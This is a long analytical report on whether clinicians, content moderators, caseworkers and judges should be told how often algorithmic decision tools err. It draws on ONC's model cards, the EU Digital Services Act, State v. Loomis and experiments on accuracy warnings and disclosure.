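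Bonta also pointed to demand for the cards. The Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, collected over 150 responses from its members in March 2025, and about 90% rated transparency about AI as important. It later introduced its own model cards in 36 health systems. The survey is weak evidence of demand, because members of such a coalition are likely to favour transparency and people can value a document they never read. Adoption by 36 health systems is stronger evidence, since it took some effort. Bonta argued that if providers find model cards hard to use, ONC should improve them.

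After 28 December, a hospital that wants the 31 attributes will have to ask for them in its vendor contract. The change may make little immediate difference to a night nurse who never had access to the cards. It matters more to the people who write that nurse's training and guidance, because they will have a record of the tool's limits only if their hospital negotiated for one.

### What clinicians want to know, and when

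ONC claims that clinicians lack the time and background for model cards, which raises the question of what they would find useful. For *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026), Mingels, Piehl and colleagues interviewed eight Dutch clinicians and eight people who develop or introduce AI in health care. Each interviewee saw three descriptions of the same model: a model card, a checklist for academic papers, and a "Model Facts" sheet, which was made for clinicians and based on the fact boxes that explain the benefits and risks of drugs.

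Most participants wanted above all to compare the patient in front of them with the patients in the training data. They asked where the data came from, how many patients it covered, and whom the developers had left out. One clinician recognised the example's population as Dutch and thought the results would apply to local patients, but still wanted to see the population's characteristics. The clinicians found a section on the balance of the training data very important but also overwhelming and too technical, and participants suggested replacing it with a table or graph.

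They found the AUC difficult and wanted measures of performance that bear on a clinical decision. They thought warnings about limits were often vague and poorly highlighted, and should name the specific uses to avoid. Mingels and colleagues give the example of INFLUENCE, a Dutch tool that estimates the risk that breast cancer will return in patients who have completed treatment intended to cure them. When it was applied to decisions about a patient's first treatment, it led to inadequate recommendations. A warning that the tool was only for patients who had finished treatment might have prevented that mistake, but a general warning that it could be inaccurate would not have.

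The participants wanted the information available whenever they needed it, inside the clinical software they already use. They preferred a short, plain statement first, with technical detail for anyone who wants it. None of the three formats seemed sufficient to them on its own.

ONC's cards covered much of this. Their 31 attributes included the make-up of the training data, the intended patients and the uses to avoid. But the regulation did not require hospitals to show the cards to the people making the decisions. It also treated the card as a document to look up, although the software already holds the patient's record. If a model was trained only on patients under 80, the software could display that limit when a clinician opens the record of an 86-year-old. The prediction might still be right, but the clinician would know to check it.

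The study is small, and its participants were probably more interested in AI than most of their colleagues. All eight clinicians worked in academic or specialist centres. The researchers invited 26 clinicians, but 18 declined, eight of them for lack of time, which lends some support to ONC's point about busy clinicians. The interviews also show only what people say they want. Mingels and colleagues did not test whether the preferred information would change a decision, or whether clinicians would still read it after many alerts.

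Hospitals could produce some of the most useful figures by recording how often their staff overturn a tool's output. One example is from WISeR, a Medicare pilot in six states in which AI vendors help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that clinician review raised the total to 84%. Clinicians therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. The AI was not necessarily wrong each time, since a cautious system may pass doubtful requests to a person. But a reviewer who knows the figure will not treat the lack of an automatic approval as strong evidence against a request.

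### Tools that count as medical devices

AI that regulators class as a medical device comes with formal instructions, but these have much the same weakness as the cards. In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to supply instructions with the product that state its intended purpose, the patients it is for, its performance characteristics and its remaining risks. The regulation does not require a performance figure on the screen where a radiologist reads a scan, and a hospital can have complete instructions on file that few of its radiologists have read.

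In the United States, many of the tools built into health records fall outside the FDA's device review. Congress exempted some decision-support software on the condition, among others, that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Nonalgorithmic concludes that the rule against discrimination will be the only federal requirement left for many tools in the record after HTI-5. That rule requires health providers to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability as inputs. Bonta expects this to become harder without the cards, which listed those inputs. A hospital could satisfy the rule without learning how often a tool's alerts are wrong.

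### What platforms publish about moderation errors

Content moderators decide whether posts, images and videos break a platform's rules, often after a classifier has flagged them. European law requires platforms to publish information about these classifiers' errors, but for the public rather than specifically for moderators.

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires all but the smallest online services to report on their content moderation at least once a year. If they use automated tools, they must describe what the tools are for and give indicators of their accuracy and possible error rate. Article 42 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to report every six months and to break down the accuracy indicators by official EU language. This breakdown could help moderators, who usually work in particular languages, because a classifier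 trained mostly on English may be much less reliable in Estonian or Maltese.

Article 17 of the Act also requires platforms to give people whose posts they remove a statement of reasons, including whether automated means were used to find the post or decide on it. Moderators have no comparable right. Platforms must publish what training and support they give moderators, but the Act does not require that training to cover the classifier's error rate. The AI Act's duties to inform and train the people who oversee a system do not apply to content moderation, because it is not among the high-risk uses listed in Annex III.

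Published accuracy figures could easily mislead even a moderator who looked them up. Platforms often let a classifier act alone on high-scoring posts and send the less certain ones to people. Suppose a classifier removes every post it scores above 0.95, and 98% of those removals are correct. Posts scoring between 0.60 and 0.95 go to moderators, and only half of them break the rules. A report could truthfully give the accuracy of automated removals as 98%, but a moderator who applied that figure to the queue would wrongly expect almost every post in it to break the rules.

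How a platform counts errors matters just as much. One convenient measure is the share of automated removals that the platform reverses on appeal. If a classifier removes 100,000 posts, 5,000 users appeal and the platform restores 1,000 posts, this measure gives an error rate of 1%. But one appeal in five succeeded, and nobody checked the other 95,000 removals, so the true rate could be far above 1%. The measure also omits harmful posts that the classifier missed, which moderators can't see in a queue of flagged posts.

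### What moderators see on the screen

A moderation tool can show the classifier's judgement as a label, a score or highlighted words. A label such as "hate speech" names the rule the post may have broken. A score suggests the classifier's confidence, but it is informative about an individual post only if it is well calibrated and the moderator knows how to read it. Highlighting marks the words that may have triggered the flag. This can speed up the work, but it can also draw attention away from the context, for example when someone quotes a racial slur to condemn it and the tool highlights the slur.

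Very little is publicly documented about which of these displays moderators at the large platforms use, or what they are told about them. Many moderators work for outside contractors and under confidentiality agreements, which adds a stage at which information can be lost and makes it hard for researchers to ask the questions that Kawakami and colleagues put to the call screeners in Allegheny County. The public record does not establish whether platforms give their published error rates to contractors, whether contractors include them in training, or whether moderators know that a classifier is weaker in the language they review. Experiments on fact-checking and on dividing moderation between people and classifiers can show how a display affects decisions, but not what employed moderators have been told.

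Platforms are well placed to give moderators better figures, because moderators produce the necessary data as they work. Each time they clear or remove a flagged post, they record whether they agreed with the classifier. A platform could check these decisions against a sample that more experienced staff review without seeing the flag, then work out how often each label is right in each language. It could then tell a moderator, for example, that four in ten of last month's "hate speech" flags in Polish were mistaken.

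## Four views on whether telling frontline users matters

Many agencies and hospitals tell their frontline staff little about how often or where a tool goes wrong. Researchers, lawyers and officials disagree about whether telling them more would help. Some think staff need the information and have a right to it. Some expect it to change little and fear it will shift blame onto staff. Others care mainly about the form it takes, and others would direct it to the people who buy and test tools. Many of the writers below hold more than one of these views.

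### The case for telling users

Anyone who reviews a tool's output has to choose what to check closely, because checking everything closely can take as long as doing the work without the tool. To choose well, a reviewer needs some idea of which mistakes the tool makes and how often.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) treats knowledge as one of four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer must have an action available that would avert the harm ("causal power"), know that harm threatens and which action would avert it ("epistemic access"), be in a state to carry it out ("self-control"), and want to do so ("fitting intentions"). Epistemic access requires only enough knowledge to do the job, but a worker who knows nothing about a tool's errors may lack it, even if they have authority and goodwill.

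*Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) describes an example from medicine of what can go wrong. A team built a model to predict, on admission, which patients would die in hospital, so as to prompt early conversations about the goals of care. At a planning meeting, somebody asked whether the model could also help decide who should go to intensive care.

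An earlier model for pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die, because hospitals had been sending them to intensive care, where they got better treatment. A doctor who used such a score to ration intensive care could deny asthma patients the treatment that had kept their risk low. The score would look normal, so the doctor would have to learn about the problem from somebody who knew how the model worked.

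Sendak and colleagues responded with the one-page "Model Facts" label, which tells clinicians when to use a model and when not to. Their example label, for a sepsis model, warns against using the model after a patient's first episode of sepsis, or in intensive care without further evaluation. It also reports how the model performs among the hospital's own patients. According to DIHI's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance*, the US government cited the label several times in HTI-1, its rule on model cards. Sendak and colleagues offered the label as a proposal that still needed rigorous testing, so it better supports the claim that clinicians need such information than the claim that they will use it.

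Other medical writers ask for similar things. *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions*, a review of AI in gynaecological cancer, says a "human in the loop" is not enough if that person cannot see the model's uncertainty, training context or performance in patient subgroups. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Medicine* says users should understand how an algorithm fails.

The case for telling users also rests on fairness to the worker. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) describes workers who had to explain an AI system's decisions to customers without knowing the reasons. One complained that the system "leaves us in the dark", and another could do little but apologise. They wanted to know which factors had led to a refusal and what the customer could change. An error rate would not have told them that, but their complaint that they had to answer for something nobody had explained to them applies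 to error rates too.

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, imagine a tool that recommends diabetes treatment and is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds. Under NHS England's guidance, a doctor who doesn't know this may still be legally accountable for a decision made with the tool's support.

### The case that telling them does little, or does harm

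*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policy documents from around the world that prescribe human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. All of them assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, concludes from research on how people work with algorithms that people mostly cannot.

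Part of the reason is that agencies usually adopt an algorithm because they expect it to predict better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. Green argues that it is harder to judge a prediction from a better predictor, whose methods are often obscure, than to make one's own. By this reasoning, telling workers the error rate helps them little, because they still cannot tell which scores are wrong.

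Green also reads the research as showing that explanations and transparency can make people worse at catching errors. Explaining how a model reached a score is different from telling users how often its scores are wrong, so this does not establish that disclosing error rates would have the same effect. If disclosing them did, that would count directly against disclosure.

Green's second objection is that oversight policies make flawed tools look safe. Officials who worry that an algorithm is inaccurate or biased require a person to review its output, and then worry less, although the algorithm hasn't changed. Austria's employment service, for example, praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, but called it only a "second opinion" when the public objected. Green argues that officials should improve or stop using a tool they would trust only with frequent human corrections. Written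 cautions can have the same effect as a requirement for review. In Green's view, Wisconsin's Supreme Court gave judges conflicting guidance when it attached a list of concerns to risk scores but also praised the scores' accuracy.

A worker who reviews a system's output can also be blamed for its errors. After Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, the companies behind the facial recognition system blamed its users. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief, who chose the system, and the vendors, who supplied it, more responsible. The notice that a match was not a positive identification could only have helped the chief's argument, because it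 showed that the detectives had been warned.

Elish (2019) named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank. Operators inferred the level from another tank, which stayed full, so they believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although the plant's managers had ignored recurring faults in the equipment that set off the accident.

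Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the automation disengaged, leaving control to the pilots, who failed to recover from a stall. News reports focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet replaced the ones on that plane.

Elish also describes a case in which operators largely escaped blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error. The technicians had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned, and the blame fell on its manufacturer. There were other reasons for this, including months of investigation before the accidents became public, but the case suggests that telling workers about a tool's faults can make them easier to blame, for example if they have signed a form confirming that they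 attended a session on false positives.

Neither Green nor Elish argues for keeping workers ignorant. The operators at Three Mile Island might have acted correctly with better information. The pilots of Flight 447 had enough information, in Elish's judgement, but little of their experience had prepared them to act on it. Elish's cases are evidence against giving people responsibility without the means to exercise it, and telling workers a tool's error rate does not by itself give them those means.

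The law can make the blame worse. Lawton and colleagues explain that, in England, an injured patient's easiest claim is for negligence by the clinician, and the employer pays. To sue the software company, the patient would have to identify and prove a defect in an opaque product. The clinician becomes a "liability sink", absorbing liability as a heat sink absorbs heat. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* adds that a lawsuit can harm clinicians personally and professionally even if somebody else pays. Professional regulators can stop a bad clinician from practising, but there is no comparable mechanism for software companies.

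*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how this might feel to a doctor. An endocrinologist sees a harmless cyst on a thyroid scan, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag could lead to an unnecessary biopsy, but rejecting it means writing a justification, reassuring the patient, and risking a claim for delayed diagnosis if the tool turns out to be right. Knowing that most such flags were false would make the medical judgement easier, but the paperwork and the legal risk would still favour the biopsy.

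Even willing reviewers get tired. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) consider clinicians' watchfulness an unreliable safeguard in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*. A brief from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when a model rarely errs, and miss its few errors. A truthful statement that a tool is 99% accurate could plausibly make clinicians less vigilant.

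### The case that form decides

Some writers accept that general cautions do little but still think informing people can help. Sendak and colleagues quote the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who observed that it is easy to publish information but hard to make it accessible to the people who could use it, intelligible to them, and assessable, meaning that they can judge whether to believe it.

Most of the usual kinds of disclosure fail at least one of these tests. A model card is inaccessible if nurses cannot open the file. An AUC is unintelligible to many clinicians, and Sendak and colleagues say it offers "no actionable guidance" to somebody who has just received an alert. A worker cannot assess a "94% confident" display unless somebody has checked its calibration. "AI can make mistakes" passes all three tests but gives the reader nothing specific to do.

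People who emphasise form therefore want information tied to the case. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* argues that explanations of a model's reasoning can be unstable or too simple, and that systems should also communicate uncertainty and have a clear way to escalate doubtful cases. Escalation helps because the worker does not have to notice the doubt unaided. Lawton and colleagues would go further and change the output itself. Instead of recommending insulin, a tool could show the likely blood results and risk of a heart attack under each treatment, for the doctor and patient to discuss.

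Others favor training. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* calls for formal training in when to trust AI and when not to. Some participants interviewed by Mingels and colleagues suggested practice sessions, and one clinician thought doctors would remember a presentation better if they could use the model the same day. Practice might also teach users things that a figure cannot. For example, a caseworker who checks twenty old summaries against their files may discover that the tool tends to miss complaints in scanned attachments, and will then know to check those attachments.

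*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) argues that overseers need understanding and control, and must also stay motivated and attentive. It therefore examines how the user interface can support all the conditions for effective oversight.

Green leaves some room for this view, calling it an "open empirical question" how far better design and training could improve oversight. One promising idea is to ask people for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's. But Green doubts that training can eliminate automation bias, or that any design would excuse an agency for using a tool it should not be using.

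The emphasis on form is hard to test because whenever a warning, display or course fails, its defenders can say that a better form would have worked. To make the view testable, they have to specify in advance which forms should succeed. Its most definite prediction is that workers will catch more errors with accurate information about individual cases than with a general warning.

### The case for informing those who can withdraw the tool

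Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, doubts that individual clinicians can carry much of the burden of governing medical AI. Price (2025), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, distinguishes three levels of governance. Central bodies such as the FDA can review a tool, a hospital can test it locally, and a clinician can judge whether it is working for a particular patient. Price argues that too much falls to clinicians, who are poorly prepared for it. Christopher Myers, a professor at Johns Hopkins, and two co-authors similarly warn of an "almost superhuman" burden on physicians, as reported in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025).

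Some faults are almost impossible for clinicians to detect from their own use of a tool. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) recounts Price's example of an algorithm that detected pneumonia on X-rays well at the hospital where it was developed, but failed at others. It had learned to recognise features of that hospital's physical environment instead of signs of disease. A radiologist at another hospital would have seen only some wrong answers, without the comparison between hospitals that explained them.

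One worker cannot easily judge a tool's validity, even with feedback on every case. Suppose a nurse receives 20 alerts a month from a sepsis tool, and 30% of its alerts are normally correct. The nurse should expect about six correct alerts a month, or four if the tool deteriorates and only 20% are correct. But even an unchanged tool will produce four or fewer by chance in about one month in four. A hospital that collects 2,000 alerts would expect 600 correct ones before the change and 400 after it, a difference far too large to be chance.

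Unfair patterns can be just as hard to see in individual cases. The California Department of Justice cites a model that the University of California San Francisco used to predict which patients would miss appointments, so that clinics could double-book those slots. Poorer and marginalised patients were double-booked more often than others. A receptionist would have seen only a crowded waiting room, but an analyst could find the pattern in a year of bookings.

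Workers also cannot fix the faults they find. A caseworker can reject a bad score, but someone else has to stop the tool from producing more. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) notes that signs of a problem may appear only in aggregate, and that intervening can require changing the data pipeline or fully retraining the model.

Price therefore proposes that the FDA and medical organisations test how AI systems perform with minimal oversight by clinicians, and that experts audit random samples of the systems' output once they are in use. Where clinicians stay involved, Price argues, hospitals should give them clear and limited roles, with training and support.

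Green proposes something similar for government. Before adopting an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that staff can oversee it as planned and that it improves their decisions. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires its city council's approval before departments use surveillance technology. After adoption, the agency would track when staff override the tool and check the overrides for racial disparities.

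This approach depends on capable institutions, and Price acknowledges that many small or poorly funded hospitals lack the staff to test tools locally. Institutions also depend on workers for information. Price (2026), in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*, observes that errors by medical AI often go unnoticed, and that regular reporting does not capture problems such as worse performance for particular groups. Staff will report more of these errors if they know what to look for, which is a reason to inform them even if they cannot judge the tool's overall validity.

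### Which views fit together

The case for telling users rests on a moral claim, that an employer owes the truth about a tool to anyone who must answer for decisions made with it, and a factual claim, that this information leads to better decisions. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) likewise lists accountability and better decisions as separate benefits of disclosure.

Suppose an agency tells a randomly chosen half of its caseworkers a tool's error rate, and both halves then make equally good decisions. This result would count against the factual claim, at least for that figure in that agency. It would not count against the moral claim, because a worker who may face discipline over a case has an interest in the facts whether or not they change the decision. Patients similarly have a claim to know a drug's side effects even if nearly all of them would take it anyway.

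The moral claim has limits too. It does not require a figure on every screen, and a plain account during training, available afterwards on request, might satisfy it. If a certain display made decisions worse, the families and patients harmed would have strong grounds to object to its use. The agency should then find a better way to tell its staff, but it would still have no good reason to keep them ignorant. Being honest with workers also does not entitle an agency to treat them as a safeguard.

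A person can therefore consistently believe that workers have a right to know a tool's error rate, that knowing it will barely change their decisions, and that regulators should do most of the testing. Stanford Medicine (2025) summarises a report from a summit held by the medical journal JAMA that combines some of these views. The report calls for future clinicians to learn when to trust algorithms and when to challenge them, and for developers, clinicians, regulators and patients to share responsibility. Case-level displays and central testing also go together, because somebody has to check a tool's calibration before its confidence levels are worth showing.

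The views conflict over whether informing workers can justify deploying a flawed tool. A hospital that believes in informed reviewers may deploy a tool with known flaws and rely on its staff to catch them. Green would first require evidence that staff can do so. The views also conflict over how to use money and time, since an hour spent training nurses to doubt an alert can't be spent finding out whether the hospital should switch it off.

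### Five questions of fact

Five factual questions divide these views.

1. Do general warnings and overall accuracy figures change decisions? If workers who receive them reject more wrong outputs without rejecting more right ones, even simple disclosure is worthwhile. If they carry on as before, or merely become warier of everything, the sceptics gain support. So do those who emphasise form, since they predict the same failure.

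2. Does case-level confidence do better? The emphasis on form gains most if workers check low-confidence outputs more closely and catch more errors as a result. If they ignore the display, or trust it when it is wrong, the sceptics are right about more than general warnings. If it helps only after local calibration, the case for institutional testing grows stronger as well.

3. Does training help? Better decisions on new cases, months after a course, would favour those who believe in learning through practice. If the benefit fades within weeks, or trained workers become more suspicious without becoming more accurate, that would favour the sceptics and strengthen the case for putting money into testing instead.

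4. Are staff free to act on what they know? If workers recognise errors but follow the tool because of deadlines, paperwork or fear of blame, more information will not help much. This would bear out Green's and Elish's concerns and put the remedy in managers' hands. If workers with time and authority do use what they know, the factual case for telling them improves. The answer also affects how to read the other evidence, because disclosure may work in an experiment where participants can freely reject an output and fail in an office that discourages it.

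5. Does anyone hold reliable validity figures to pass on? If vendors or agencies have good local figures and keep them from staff, telling staff is cheap and the moral claim applies with full force. If nobody has measured the tool's performance where it is used, testing has to come first, as those who favour institutional oversight argue. Until then, the most an honest employer can tell its workers is that nobody knows how often the tool is wrong.

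## Whether general warnings and accuracy figures change decisions

Since 2016, any Wisconsin judge who receives a COMPAS risk score before sentencing must also receive a written list of the tool's weaknesses. This list is one of the best-known general warnings about an algorithm, and researchers have tested it directly.

### The warning in State v. Loomis

COMPAS is a commercial tool that estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime. The rule about warnings comes from the case of Eric Loomis, whom prosecutors accused of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report on Loomis's background that included three high COMPAS scores, on a scale of one to ten, for his risk of reoffending before trial, reoffending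 in general and reoffending violently.

In that report, the state's corrections department had already warned that risk scores are not meant to determine how severe a sentence is or whether an offender goes to prison. The prosecutor still cited the scores as factors in the sentence. The judge then ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, and the results of the risk tools. Loomis got six years in prison, according to ProPublica, a news organisation that had investigated COMPAS.

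Loomis asked the trial court for a new sentencing hearing, arguing among other things that a defendant cannot challenge the accuracy of a secret formula. The judge refused, explaining that the scores had only reinforced the other evidence and that the sentence would have been the same without them. Loomis appealed, but the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted the judge's explanation and upheld the sentence. The judge may have been right, but people defending a decision are poorly placed to know what they would have decided without a given piece of evidence. The record shows that the judge knew the scores were not meant for choosing between prison and probation, but cited them when choosing prison.

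Justice Bradley (2016), in *State v. Loomis*, wrote for the majority that courts may go on considering COMPAS scores if the report cautions the judge that:

- the developer treats the tool as a trade secret and does not disclose how it weighs the factors or calculates the scores
- the scores rest on data about groups, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual
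- some studies have raised questions about whether the scores class a disproportionate number of minority offenders as high-risk
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change
- the developer designed the tool for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

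The court also barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison somebody or for how long, and from letting the scores determine whether the person can live safely under supervision in the community. Judges must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. The court wanted the cautions kept up to date so that, for example, the results of a Wisconsin validation study would replace the statement that no such study existed.

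The required cautions contain no error rate, and the court left out the figures it had discussed from three sources. A California study had found that the general reoffending scale reached the conventional standard of 0.70 for predictive accuracy and that the violence scale did not. ProPublica had found that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate of white defendants, a finding the developer disputed. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its own staff to disagree with such a tool in about 10% of cases. A judge who reads the cautions learns that the tool may overrate minority offenders, but can't tell whether to treat a Black defendant's score of eight as a seven or a four.

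The justices had trouble understanding the tool. Justice Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote separately that the court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS works and got few answers. She also thought the court was wrong to refuse a brief from the developer. She would have required judges to assess the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record in each case, which demands more of them than receiving a list. Chief Justice Roggensack, worried about a different ambiguity, wrote that judges may consider COMPAS but not rely on it.

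A judge probably cannot keep those two apart. Christopher Slobogin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, told ProPublica that, all else being equal, a high score will make a person much less likely to get the minimum sentence or avoid prison, whatever the instructions. Loomis had not brought an equal-protection claim, and the ruling did not end the dispute about race. In 2020 a federal court in Wisconsin let an equal-protection claim of racial bias in COMPAS proceed, according to *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025).

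### Testing the warning

Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, tested whether the Wisconsin court's warnings change what people decide. They recruited 878 Americans with jury experience but no legal training. The participants judged past cases from a set of fifty in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. For each case, they estimated the likelihood of reoffending, stated their confidence, and decided whether to grant bail. In the main version, they did this once unaided and again after seeing the tool's prediction, and some also received the court's warnings.

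The warnings changed the estimates and the participants' confidence but not the bail decisions, and participants got no better at identifying the defendants who went on to reoffend.

A warning can easily change someone's estimate without changing their decision. Suppose a participant would refuse bail to anybody with more than a 50% chance of reoffending. If a warning lowers their estimate for one defendant from 75% to 65%, they still refuse bail. Researchers who surveyed participants only about perceived risk or confidence would have concluded that the warnings worked.

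Engel and Grgić-Hlača then changed the experiment in several ways, to see whether a better warning or a different set-up would do more.

| Change to the experiment | Result |
|---|---|
| Warnings in plain, accessible language | Essentially the same |
| Participants also learn that the tool's accuracy is low | Essentially the same |
| No unaided decision before seeing the prediction | Warnings still do not affect bail decisions |
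| More cases of violent crime, with predictions of either general or violent reoffending | Essentially the same |
| Feedback on the true outcomes, and a reward for correct answers | A small effect, only weakly significant |
| Feedback, reward and strong graphic warnings together | Participants follow the advice less, especially when it is closer to the truth |

These variants rule out some simple explanations for the warning's failure. Plain language did no better, so legal language was not the obstacle. The warnings also failed when participants had made no prior decision, so reluctance to change an earlier decision does not explain the failure. Most importantly for disclosure in general, adding the tool's low accuracy to the warning made essentially no difference.

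The last variant, which combined nearly everything an employer might try, had the most troubling result. It reduced reliance, but on the wrong outputs, because participants became less willing to follow the advice when it was good. They did worse than if they had rejected outputs at random, which already loses correct decisions when the tool is more accurate than the person using it, as the 100-case example showed.

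That result could be due to chance, because it comes from one of several variants, and testing more variants makes it more likely that one will produce a striking result by chance. The comparisons that found no effect could have missed a small benefit, because the 878 participants were split among all the versions, which left far fewer people in each comparison. But a court or agency that relies on a warning as a safeguard needs more than a small benefit.

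### What laypeople can show about judges

The participants were not judges, and they decided about bail, while Wisconsin's rule concerns sentencing. The same two researchers and a colleague explained the choice of laypeople in a paper on an earlier experiment, *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, 2019). They argue that judges differ in their experience with such tools, the cases they usually see, and their communities' attitudes to jailing people, and that these differences could distort a comparison. But assigning judges to groups at random would even out the differences, as it does with laypeople, provided there were enough judges, and the real obstacle is recruiting that many.

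According to *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021), studies of laypeople can reveal general patterns in how people use algorithmic advice, and laypeople's accuracy is arguably a benchmark for experts. But participants in these studies make predictions, not real decisions. A participant who gets a case wrong loses at most a small bonus, while a judge may face newspaper coverage if someone they release commits a violent crime.

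That difference affects how judges use a score. Albright (2023) studied real bail decisions and found that judges made lenient decisions 50% more often in marginal cases when an algorithm recommended leniency. The pattern fits the idea that judges face less blame for a visible mistake when the algorithm recommended the same decision. A warning about accuracy would do little to weaken that motive, because a judge who doubts a score can still benefit from having followed it.

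Real judges may also rely on scores more than laypeople do, so a warning might change their decisions more, for better or worse. In the experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, machine advice had only a small effect on laypeople's predictions. If participants in the later experiment paid as little attention to the tool, even an excellent warning could hardly have changed their decisions. Judges also know more law, see more of the case and, in Wisconsin, must give reasons that stand without the score. The later experiment is therefore good evidence that a list of cautions does not by itself help people pick out bad predictions, but much weaker evidence about how much the list changes the total weight judges give to scores.

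*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge at bail hearings saw the recommendation of a pretrial risk tool, the Public Safety Assessment, in some cases and not in others. The two groups of cases were about the same size. Without the recommendation, the judge required cash bail in 238 cases, and the tool would have recommended it in 149 of them (63%). With the recommendation, the judge required cash bail in 243 cases, and the tool had recommended it in 173 of them (71%). The judge required cash bail about as often with the recommendation as without it, but a little more often in cases where the tool's recommendation was cash bail. The trial varied whether the judge saw the recommendation, not whether the judge saw a warning about it, but the same method would work for a warning.

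### When an accuracy figure changes decisions

Stating a tool's accuracy sometimes changes what people do. In 2019 Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach published experiments in which laypeople predicted the outcomes of speed dates with help from a model. The researchers varied the model's stated accuracy and the accuracy participants then observed. Both affected how often participants changed their predictions to match the model's and how much they reported trusting it. The effect of the stated accuracy also depended on the observed accuracy. An employer's figure may therefore influence new staff more than those who have formed their own impression from a few months of cases. That impression can easily be wrong, as the earlier example of the nurse with 20 alerts a month showed.

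In another study from 2019, Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, which people do barely better than chance. Showing them a model's predictions raised their accuracy by more than a fifth, and telling them explicitly that the model performed well raised it further. The model was much better than the participants at this task, so anything that made them follow it more was bound to help, even if they didn't learn to recognise its mistakes.

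Both studies show that an accuracy figure can change how much people rely on AI. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) examined when this improves decisions. It used transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, an American game show from the 1950s in which three contestants all claim to be the same person and two of them are lying. GPT-4, a language model, picked the right contestant in 56% of 132 transcripts, against 33% for random guessing. The researchers created three AI advisers by selecting transcripts that GPT-4 had got right or wrong, so that the advisers were right in one, two and three cases out of five.

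The experiment divided 545 people into six groups of about 90. Each participant read five transcripts and guessed who was telling the truth, then saw the AI's guess for each one and could keep their own answer or switch. They earned three dollars if their final answer on a randomly chosen transcript was right. Before deciding whether to switch, half the groups were told how many of the five the AI had got right.

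With the best adviser, participants improved on their own guesses, and learning its accuracy made little difference. With the middling adviser, they did not improve even when they knew its accuracy, and they did slightly but not significantly worse when they didn't. With the worst adviser, participants who did not know its accuracy followed it too often and became significantly less accurate than they had been alone. Those who knew it had been right only once in five relied on it less and avoided that loss.

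Disclosure therefore clearly helped only when the tool was bad and people expected it to be good. Bhattacharya and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Let u be the user's own accuracy, e the accuracy the user expects of the tool, and a the tool's real accuracy. The user follows the tool if e is greater than u or, once the real accuracy is disclosed, if a is greater than u. Disclosure therefore changes the decision only if u lies between e and a.

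If a user who is right half the time expects a tool to be right 70% of the time and learns that its accuracy is 60%, following it is still the better choice, because the tool is more accurate than the user. If the real figure is 40%, the user should stop following it. The participants' expectations fit this account. Bhattacharya and colleagues asked them how many guesses they thought the AI had got right, and attribute the excessive reliance on the weaker advisers entirely to participants expecting too much of them.

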